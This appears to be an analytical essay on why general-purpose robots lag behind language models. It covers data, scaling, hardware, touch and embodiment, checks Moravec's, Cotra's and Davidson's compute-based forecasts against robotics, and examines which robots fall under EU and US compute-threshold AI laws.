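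Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument works for a robot three times slower than a person, which would do nearly seven hours of human work a day, but not for one ten times slower, which would do only two.

They see transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing one task in the setting where it had trained. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions. π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy other homes, though often not on the first try. The longest commercial record in laundry came from DYNA Robotics, whose robots folded over 200,000 towels for business customers in three months, but towels are much more alike than a family's clothes.

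Later models are more reliable and transfer better. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reports average success of 99 percent on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, up from 64 percent for the company's previous model, GEN-0. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems. A robot running π0.7 that had never trained on laundry folded a T-shirt about as well as expert operators did when they first tried it by remote control. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten short tasks, and 83 percent after ten small updates using five minutes of data per task.

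These are developers' own results on tasks they chose. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human help, but a run of that length is still compatible with a failure rate of 3.5 percent. Its run of 1,800 blocks is much stronger evidence. Long chores are also harder than short ones. A robot that completes each step 99 percent of the time and can't recover from errors will finish a 50-step job only 61 percent of the time. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots still failed about 88 percent of household tasks. The best models now do certain short tasks very reliably but still can't do most housework.

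### Scarce data

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the gap: scarce robot data and limited hardware. It bases the first on conversations with roboticists and on public comments, including a 2024 presentation that contrasted the largest public robot datasets with the far larger training set of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Robot data are slow to collect because a person usually has to operate the robot. Sartor and Thompson (2024) point out in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that the amount of data grows only in proportion to the hours people work, and that one robot can't supply more than 24 hours of data a day.

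Generalist AI disputes that this is still a problem. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had gathered 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, compared with about 500 hours of robot data for DreamZero, and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had half a million hours, and it said its base models train on recordings from cheap devices that people wear, without any robot data.

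Generalist AI's results support Epoch AI's explanation for the earlier models. When Generalist AI trained models of different sizes on its data, the one with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while the one with 7 billion kept getting better. Extra compute became useful once there was enough data, so a developer with a few hundred hours of recordings would have had much less reason to buy it.

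DreamZero made up for the shortage of robot data in another way, with compute spent on video. Ye and colleagues trained it and rival vision-language models on the same 500 hours of robot data, although the rivals had already trained on thousands of hours. On familiar tasks in new places, DreamZero completed 62 percent of the work on average, and the best rival completed 27 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 40 and 16 percent. They credit DreamZero's video generator, which had already learned from web video how things move.

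### How fast performance improves with scale

If compute were holding robots back, adding more of it should help. Sartor and Thompson looked for such effects in 327 papers and fitted a separate curve to each experiment that had at least three data points. For data, the curve was

error rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, and A, α and E are numbers chosen to fit the experiment. They used the same form for model size and compute. The median α was 0.217 for data, 0.172 for model size and 0.105 for compute. If E is zero, halving the error rate therefore takes about 24 times as much data, 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute.

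The 327 papers don't show that compute matters least, because only one of them varied compute. It did so by making more passes over the same data, so its results are little evidence of what compute can do with new data. Its experiments also used at most 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, several thousand times less than π0.5.

The evidence for the curves is generally weak. A formula with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points, so a close fit to a small experiment proves little. Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but they measured robots by failed tasks and language models by prediction loss, which need not fall at the same rate.

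The average α for data was 0.389 on familiar tasks, where halving the error rate would take about 6 times as much data, and 0.155 on unfamiliar ones, where it would take nearly 90 times as much. This fits Rivière and Denain's view that transfer is the bottleneck.

The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67 percent. If such curves held, raising that to 99 percent through data alone would take about ten million times as much data, at the median α. GEN-1 achieved a similar improvement with roughly twice as much data as GEN-0. On the same curve, doubling the data would cut GEN-0's failure rate only from 36 to 31 percent. The rest of the improvement must have come from additional compute and better methods, including learning by trial and error, but Generalist AI doesn't separate their effects.

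The company's own published scaling curves show that more pretraining data reduces errors in predicting the next movement on all 16 sets of tasks it tried. Success rates also rose with more data in blind tests on real robots. A forecaster can't convert these results into FLOP, because the company states compute only relative to its own 7-billion-parameter model.

### Limits on board

A robot has to act before its surroundings change, which limits the size of its model. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. Electrical power also limits model size. A modern data-centre chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, which would empty a humanoid's 2-kilowatt-hour battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot stood still. The best chip made for robots draws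 at most 130 watts and has about a tenth of the data-centre chip's computing power.

Even with a cap on model size, a developer can use more training compute by giving a small model more data. But Generalist AI's smallest model stopped improving when the company tried this, so the cap probably does hold training compute down where data are plentiful.

Developers have started to get around the limit by moving the model off the robot. π0.7 runs on a single H100 nearby, and DreamZero runs on two even faster chips. DreamZero at first needed 5.7 seconds to work out the robot's next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have stood idle most of the time. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, mostly through software. Chiam and colleagues found that one data-centre chip could then serve seven robots in turn. They expect large models in data centres to do the planning while small ones on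 board handle fast reactions. If they are right, the limit will matter mainly where the connection is poor or the robot has to react within a few milliseconds.

### Whether dexterity needs touch

Hardware may also hold robots back because their hands have little sense of touch. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from video, because human dexterity depends on touch, which the videos don't record and the robots lack comparable sensors to detect. If he is right, compute-based forecasts will predict dexterous robots too early, because more training compute can't supply the missing touch data.

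Since then, robots have done more by sight than many people expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* interviews the creator of a set of robot challenges. He chose them partly because he thought they would require force sensing. Two of the challenges were turning a key and spreading peanut butter, and Physical Intelligence's robots did both without force sensors, after training on more demonstrations. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

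This only partly answers Brooks. Rivière and Denain note that success on these challenges averaged about 52 percent, and that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person. It also lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Such robots do get some information about contact. The π models receive the joint positions, and a joint that stops short of its target is a crude sign that the arm has hit something.

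In describing its data, Generalist AI reports that people who operate robots remotely work more slowly and less fluidly, partly because they can't feel what the robot touches. This supports Brooks on one point, since touch clearly helps people give good demonstrations, even if a robot can later copy some of them by sight. The 2026 results are evidence against the claim that dexterity always needs touch, but they don't show that vision is enough for fitting cables in a cramped case, where the hand blocks the camera.

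### Whether the body explains the gap

The remaining explanation for these robots' low training compute, that their bodies replace computation, doesn't fit their performance. If it were right, they should perform well despite their modest training, as passive walkers do on a ramp. Most of them perform badly, and they improve when developers train them more. On three tasks, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time after training with more data, more compute and better methods, compared with an average of 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model without pretraining. The company calls its comparisons between GEN-0 and GEN-1 like for like, which implies that the arms and grippers stayed the same. If so, the body was already good enough for those tasks, and the controller was limiting performance.

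Low training compute alone is no evidence that a robot's body is replacing computation. The same 6 × 10²² FLOP could belong to a robot with an excellent hand, to one whose developers ran out of recordings, or to one whose model had to fit on a small chip. Only a controlled comparison of different bodies could show that the body is replacing computation.

Generalist AI's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* (July 2026) comes fairly close to measuring how a robot's hand affects training compute. The company fine-tuned GEN-1 for different tools and measured how much the model's parameters changed. They changed by 2.5 to 11.4 percent, and by more for a power screwdriver than for a pair of tongs. So the hand affects how much a model has to learn. But the two tools also do different jobs, which could explain some of the difference, and the change in parameters doesn't measure compute.

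### Trading in both directions

Warehouse picking is the only handling task in commercial production, and it is also where hardware and surroundings help the controller most. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks items from shelves and stows them, works at close to human speed in an area without people. It can move only a short distance up, down or sideways, and it calls for human help with the rare item it can't handle. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes, needs an employee to bring it to the right container. These arrangements remove uncertainty that sensors would otherwise have to measure, as a gripper with sloping jaws or a bag of coffee grounds does within a single grasp.

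The design of an object can also make it easier for a robot to handle. Rivière and Denain describe a demonstration in which a robot from Berkeley positioned planks for an IKEA shelf, but the last plank had purpose-built handles. In another, a robot put earphones into their charging case, where magnets probably pulled them into place. Such aids reduce the sensing and control a robot needs, but each applies to one job. Few people would rebuild their kitchen around a robot, as a company can with its warehouse.

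Developers also do the opposite, using learned control to compensate for an imprecise body. Researchers introduced ALOHA, a system of two inexpensive arms, in 2023 to test whether learning could make such hardware do delicate work. A traditional industrial arm can place a part without visual feedback because its expensive joints are stiff and accurate. ALOHA's arms are neither stiff nor accurate, but its policy, trained on demonstrations, uses camera images to keep correcting the movement, so it could slot a battery into a remote control. The later ALOHA Unleashed took 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train.

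This approach also has limits. Rivière and Denain report that a Google DeepMind robot learned to lace shoes from 2,000 demonstrations and succeeded 70 percent of the time. With messier starting positions, it succeeded only 40 percent of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

Training one model on many bodies further reduces its dependence on any particular body. Robots that choose where to grip an object have usually needed a new model for each new gripper, according to *GraspGen-X* (2026). Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single walking policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, and it worked on real robots that were not among them. Generalist AI has collected data with about 9,000 variations of grippers and tools. When its staff swapped the tool mid-task, the same model finished the task in a different way. The company concludes that with a good enough model, the shape of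 the hand becomes "secondary".

That describes where much of the industry is heading, though it goes too far, since no model can make a spatula turn a screw. A developer who wants one model to work with any cheap arm has to train it on far more varied data than a single well-designed hand would require. The training compute of such robots may therefore rise because their bodies contribute less to the task, the reverse of what happened with passive walkers.

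## What compute-based forecasts assume about robots

Decades before anyone trained a foundation model to control a robot, forecasters estimated how much computing a robot would need. The best known is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose predictions are now old enough to check. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson later used similar arithmetic to predict AI in general. The main forecasts of 2026 leave out physical work.

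### From the retina to the brain

Moravec had to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges or movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

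1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is a simple step such as adding two numbers, so it is roughly comparable to a FLOP.

The step from retina to brain is the weak one, because it applies a figure for edge detection to tissue that plans, remembers and moves the hands. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a tenth of the later figure. But a tenfold error would shift the forecast date by only 3.3 years at the pace of the late 1990s, when computing power at a given price was doubling every year.

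The estimate covers only run-time compute. Moravec foresaw that robots would learn on factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as their own, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every machine. But he didn't estimate how much computing the training would take. He made no allowance for the body either, because he thought that engineers had already solved that problem and that the obstacle was the brain. "It is not the mechanical 'body' that is unattainable", he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* in 1999, since factories already had arms good enough for manual work.

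### What arrived, and when

Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with 5,000 MIPS and roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Later generations would have the computing power of a mouse (100,000 MIPS), then a monkey (5 million MIPS) and, by 2040, a human.

Computers kept to this schedule or beat it. Desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS in the early 2000s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, before 2030. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, peaks just short of that, at 82.6 trillion operations per second. The H100, a data-centre chip, peaks at about ten times his figure for the brain. These chips reach their peak only when they do the same operation on many numbers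 at once, but most of the work in neural networks is of that kind.

Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like competence possible. The increase came more or less on time, but by 1999 he expected such robots in 2010, and the slides for a later talk, *Robots*, put them in 2020. The Robot Report (2026) says that companies have struggled to get robots other than vacuum cleaners into homes. The company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in late 2025 and expected to make its first deliveries to American homes in 2026. Moravec had listed taking out the trash as a task for robots in 2010, but in February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that robots' ability to do it was still seriously limited, even in the laboratory.

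In the summary of his talk, Moravec expected robot vacuum cleaners around 2005 and thought they would have to learn their way around the home. The first Roomba went on sale earlier, in 2002, and made no map. It drove about, turned when it bumped into something, and had a round body that could rotate on the spot without catching on the furniture. Its simple behaviour and suitable shape made the computing needed for maps unnecessary, so a forecast based on that computing would have given too late a date. This approach worked because a vacuum cleaner can cross the same patch of floor twice, or miss one, without much harm.

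Moravec also described what would count against his view. If more computing power did not eventually produce human-level ability, robots would still lack some skills once they had enough power to match the whole brain. By his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, robots have reached that point, since π0.7 runs on an H100, yet they still can't do most housework. This suggests that run-time compute has not been the main obstacle for the past few years. It doesn't mean that brains have some ability that computers lack, which was the alternative Moravec had in mind. The robots may need more training, or the brain may do more operations per second than he estimated (Cotra's figure was ten times higher).

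Moravec was closer to the truth about the body, at least for light chores. People can fold laundry and tidy rooms by operating today's robots remotely, and a body that can do a chore under human control mainly needs a better controller. Remote operation doesn't test durability, though, which Moravec knew was important. He reported that factories wanted six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

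### Moravec's paradox

Moravec is better known for a paradox than for the dates he forecast. Tasks that people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup, are harder for computers than tasks people find difficult, such as proving a theorem. He told IT World Canada that vacuuming a rug is much harder for a computer than proving theorems. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on recognising things and finding their way for hundreds of millions of years, so their brains have large and highly refined machinery for both. Arithmetic was irrelevant to survival, and people do it slowly with machinery that evolved for other purposes.

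Moravec's 1998 article on computer hardware compares human abilities to a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memory are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that covers the lowlands first. He expected it to cover the peaks by about the middle of the 21st century.

This conflicts with the idea that a good body lets a robot move with little computation. Walking should need more computing than chess if a skill's height corresponds to the computing it needs, but little if legs and springs produce much of the movement on their own. ANYmal's walking policy takes roughly 25 million operations per second, or 25 MIPS, on the assumptions used earlier. Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS, about 120,000 times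 as much. The ANYmal figure leaves out mapping the ground, and Deep Blue relied on brute force, but these two facts hardly account for such a large difference.

By 1994 robotics programs typically had 30 MIPS available, enough to run ANYmal's policy. Training the policy on such a computer would have taken up to 49 years, but a machine a thousand times as powerful, like those Moravec imagined in factories, would have needed at most 18 days. As with the Earth Simulator, researchers lacked simulators and learning methods more than computing power.

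None of this proves that the body replaced computation, because the racing drone's policy is even smaller and its body doesn't help it balance. Hand-eye coordination fits the paradox better, since π0.5 took far more compute to train than ANYmal and is much less reliable. The paradox has held up well as a prediction that physical skills would arrive late, but it is a poor guide to how much compute they take. Evolution refined bodies as well as brains over those hundreds of millions of years, so a skill's age doesn't show how much of it depends on computation.

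### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* sets out her 2020 forecast. Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run a brain-like program, while Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one. She used several reference points from biology, which she called anchors. For her estimates based on neural networks, the formula was

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. The horizon H is the number of seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback, and K × Pᵅ is the number of such pieces it needs. A robot finds out within a second or so whether it has dropped a cup. If it had to wait a month to find out whether a repaired pipe leaked, H would be about 2.6 million times larger, and so would the estimate.

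The formula has no term for a body. A better body could reduce P or the number of examples, but Cotra did not model this. She also chose to leave out the computation needed to simulate the model's surroundings. This is reasonable for a model that works with text, images or video, because supplying the data takes very little computing. She was less sure about models that must learn in a rich simulated world, but still thought running the model would probably take most of the compute. She noted that game-playing programs used about as much computing as the games themselves, and that the programs had more room to grow.

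The assumption probably fails for walking robots like ANYmal, because the learning itself takes so little compute, but it holds much better for a model with billions of parameters that learns from recordings.

The evolution anchor depends on it most. Here Cotra estimated how much computation all animals' nervous systems had done since the first neurons. She took the typical animal to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations per second. With about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, over about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

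10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The evolution anchor counts nervous systems but not the bodies they controlled or the world those bodies lived in. Rerunning evolution on a computer would mean simulating both in some form. Simulating and training one ANYmal robot took at most 16 billion operations per simulated second. If a worm's body and surroundings took a thousandth as much, they would still need 1,600 times as much computing as its nervous system, and the anchor would rise to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP. A cruder simulation might be enough, so the increase could be far smaller. But leaving out the body makes this anchor too low and the forecast too early. The effect on Cotra's overall date is small because she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent. Epoch AI explains that she reserved another 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

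Anchors based on the human brain have a different problem when people apply them to robots. The brain works with the help of a human body, so estimates of its computation are already lower by whatever amount that body saves. A robot's body would reduce the computation needed below that level only if it suited the job better than a human body, as wheels do on a smooth floor. A robot with clumsier hands and less sense of touch might need more computation than the brain.

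Cotra's date now looks too late, but for reasons unrelated to bodies. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods make each operation more productive. Forecasters multiply compute by this gain in productivity to get effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold per year. Epoch AI's later figures imply 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with a 3.0-fold gain from better methods. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance in question, takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second, so a single wrong growth rate can move a forecast by ten years.

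### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report on how fast AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Based on Cotra's distribution of training requirements, his central estimate was that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. His best guess was that training one to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take a ten-thousandth as much.

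He then simulated how quickly developers would cover that distance, using

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Research spending improves the software and the chips. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research and economic growth, which in turn fund larger training runs. In the median simulation, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, and gets there in 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecaster John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030.

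Davidson's definition of a cognitive task includes more physical work than it seems to. It covers any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. For a plumber, this includes looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what movements to make from second to second, but not the "pure physical labour". In a robot, the definition would cover everything the controller does and nothing the body does. The model therefore assumes that enough compute will produce a plumber's motor skills, although it doesn't represent data or training environments. Robots have most obviously lacked these inputs, so the model is likely to predict robot plumbers too early.

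Elsewhere, the model treats the body as equipment. It assumes that a fixed share of economic tasks requires machines, whether people or AI do the work. Davidson guessed that if AI did all the cognitive work but nobody built more machines, world output would rise only about sixfold. So in his model, a shortage of robot bodies can hold back the economy, but a better body can't reduce the compute its controller needs.

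### What forecasts cover in 2026

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines don't concern robots. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predict that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI has already sped up progress at one leading laboratory by a factor of about 1.7. Their model still uses effective compute, but they no longer derive the amount required from brains. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, Lifland and colleagues explain that they prefer to set this amount by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

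A better robot hand wouldn't change any of these dates, because AI research doesn't require one. The forecasts mislead about robots only if readers take "all white-collar work" to mean all work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also explicitly excludes mainly physical jobs, such as those of electricians and nurses. The institute asked its panel when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation", at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) said 2047.

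Forecasts of physical work are rarer, and most don't start from compute. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America projection of 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060, based on ageing populations, committed capital and falling costs. The projection covers only the number of robots, so it could come true even if most of them could do very little.

The best evidence of what researchers expect is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Respondents gave at least an even chance that a well-resourced laboratory could build a laundry-folding robot within ten years. Robots folded basic laundry in February 2026, which suggests that this forecast was cautious. The survey also covered a two-legged robot that could beat the best human runners over 5 kilometres. The autonomous humanoid that won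 Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than the human record of about 12 minutes 35 seconds.

The answers about work as a whole are hard to use. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds of all occupations being fully automatable until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so much of the gap of about 70 years probably comes from their wording. Comparisons between occupations are more informative, because the wording was the same. Between 2016 and the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Frontier training compute grew enormously in those years, so researchers evidently didn't expect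 that growth to bring the automation of physical jobs closer as quickly as the automation of their own.

### How far a better body moves the date

Suppose training a robot takes R operations, and developers have C available today, an amount that grows by a factor of g each year. They must wait ln(R / C) / ln g years, so a body that divides R by k makes the robot possible ln k / ln g years earlier, the formula given at the start. The current level of compute cancels out, so the time saved depends only on k and g. The table uses three growth rates: Epoch AI's figure for compute alone, the middle of the range for robot models in its earlier data, and the rate for effective compute, which includes better methods.

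| Compute saved by the body | g = 3.6 (compute alone) | g = 4.5 (robot models) | g = 10.7 (effective compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 100-fold | 3.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.4 years | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |

The last column applies only if methods for training robots improve as fast as methods for training language models, which are the source of most of its figure. Even in the other columns, a body has to save a great deal of compute to matter. Nobody has measured k for a large robot model, but even a fivefold saving would make a robot arrive only a little over a year sooner. That is less than the error that other causes introduce into most forecasts. Davidson, for instance, thought that AI able to do all cognitive tasks might need anywhere from ten times to a hundred million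 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them.

These figures hold only while compute is the constraint, since a robot also needs data and hardware. If compute would be sufficient in 2028 but data only in 2032, a body that cuts the required compute a hundredfold would move the date for sufficient compute to about 2025, but the robot would still arrive in 2032.

A body that reduces the need for data could matter much more, because data often grow by a steady amount each year instead of multiplying. Suppose a company has half a million hours of recordings and adds 10,000 hours a week, roughly Generalist AI's position in the past year. If a skill needed 10 million hours, the company would wait 18 years. If a better hand cut the requirement tenfold, it would wait one year. Companies will probably speed up their collection or substitute video and simulation, which would make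 the difference smaller. But embodiment could still bring robots forward by many years, and a forecaster who tracks only training compute would miss it.

### Whether general models could speed up robots

Robots may also improve through AI systems not designed to control them. ameliakmichael made this case in an August 2026 essay, which also appeared as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). She concedes that a better language model doesn't usually produce a better robot currently, because the small vision-language models inside robot models already interpret instructions and recognise objects well enough.

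She thinks this could change once general models are capable enough. They might then control robots themselves, most likely by making the larger decisions and leaving moment-to-moment movement to smaller policies. The start-up Waddle Labs is trying something like this with existing models, though she doesn't know how well it works.

General models might also help people train robots. Today's simulators handle friction and contact poorly, so a policy for delicate handling usually also needs real-world data. A sufficiently capable model might work out the missing physics and build a much more realistic simulator. It might also infer the forces and movements a person used from ordinary video, or invent a better training method. Robots could then improve without the years of data collection that present trends imply, and anyone who extrapolated those trends would expect capable robots later than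 they actually arrive.

DreamZero's success with web video is some evidence for the part about video, but its developers still needed robot recordings, and it did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. ameliakmichael mentions a similar limit in a navigation system from the robot maker Figure. Figure trained the system only on first-person video recorded by people, but the controllers that moved the robot's body came from remote operation and simulation.

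She gives two reasons why the spillover might not happen or might not matter. First, advanced robots may need information that only real-world data can supply, however capable the model analysing the existing data. As evidence, she notes that coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but have not dramatically accelerated robotics. Second, robot models may become good enough with current methods before general models have much effect.

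If her argument is right, forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project would matter for robots after all. Automated researchers in 2027 could immediately start improving simulators and robot policies, since they would do most of that work on computers. They would still have to test the results on real machines, and tests of wear, grip and breakage take about as long for an AI researcher as for a human. The dates for white-collar AI therefore indicate when robotics research might speed up, and the robots would come later. An early sign of this spillover would be a new general model that improved robots within months of its release, without additional robot data. She says no release so far has had a dramatic effect on robotics.

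## Which robots compute-threshold laws cover

Legislators who count only compute may leave robots out of the law altogether, just as forecasters who do so may misjudge when a robot will arrive. The compute thresholds of the European Union and three American states apply only to models that can do many different jobs. Most robots' controllers are too specialised to qualify and too small to reach the thresholds. Whether leaving them out is a fault depends on what the thresholds are for and on how well other laws deal with dangerous machines.

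### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training content. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes such a risk once cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The threshold may change; LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

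The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test for the lower tier. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. An earlier draft had a threshold of 10²² and no condition about outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify at any size, while a model below 10²³ may still qualify if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

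California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The laws define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

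The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. One listed cause is a model acting without supervision in a way that would be murder or assault if a human did it. The legislators evidently had physical harm in mind, but only harm from frontier models.

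Robot developers often build on someone else's model, and the EU counts the compute used to train that model. The Act's recitals include pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total. But a company that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

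Illinois also counts the original training run together with later modifications, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms for the signed law. The engrossed text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using that much computing power, so it is unclear whether a robot company that adds a little training to another company's huge model would count as a frontier developer.

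### Five machines

The table applies these rules to five kinds of machine.

| Machine | General-purpose under the EU's test? | Above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶? | What decides the result | Inherited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with no processor | no | no | nobody trained a model | none |
| Walking controller trained in simulation | no | no | size, output and generality each exclude it | none |
| Autonomous drone | no | no | size, output and generality each exclude it | none |
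| Robot foundation model that outputs only movements | not by the indicative test, but arguable | no, on published figures | output in the EU, size in the US | counts, but is too small |
| Robot directed by a frontier model | yes, for the directing model | yes, for the directing model | size and generality of the directing model | makes no difference |

Comoretto's lamp-following robot has no processor, so it has no training compute to count. It probably isn't an AI system under EU law either. The AI Act's definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A court is unlikely to accept that the robot's body computes and so infers a direction from the light, because by that reasoning a thermostat would be an AI system too. The silicone arm in the water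 tank is a harder case, because a computer fitted weights to data and used them to turn the arm's movements into answers.

The walking controllers described earlier took less than 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, which is less than 1/500,000 of the lower European figure. But more compute would not bring them under these laws because, like the speech transcriber, they are too narrow. If ANYmal's policy were trained with a billion times as much compute, it would exceed every threshold but still only turn sensor readings into joint angles for walking.

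Compute-threshold laws don't cover a racing drone's policy either, for the same reasons. The AI Act doesn't apply to drones used exclusively for military purposes, whatever their compute.

Robot foundation models are the hardest to classify. GR00T-N1.5 took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, mostly inherited compute, so it passes the EU's size test for a general-purpose model. It fails the output test because it produces only movements, though the Commission could still argue that a model able to handle many objects in many places is general enough. DreamZero does a similar job but also predicts a short video, so it might pass the output test if the compute used to train its video generator brings its total above 10²³ FLOP. Two robots with the same arms and the same chores could therefore fall under different rules because one robot's model also predicts video.

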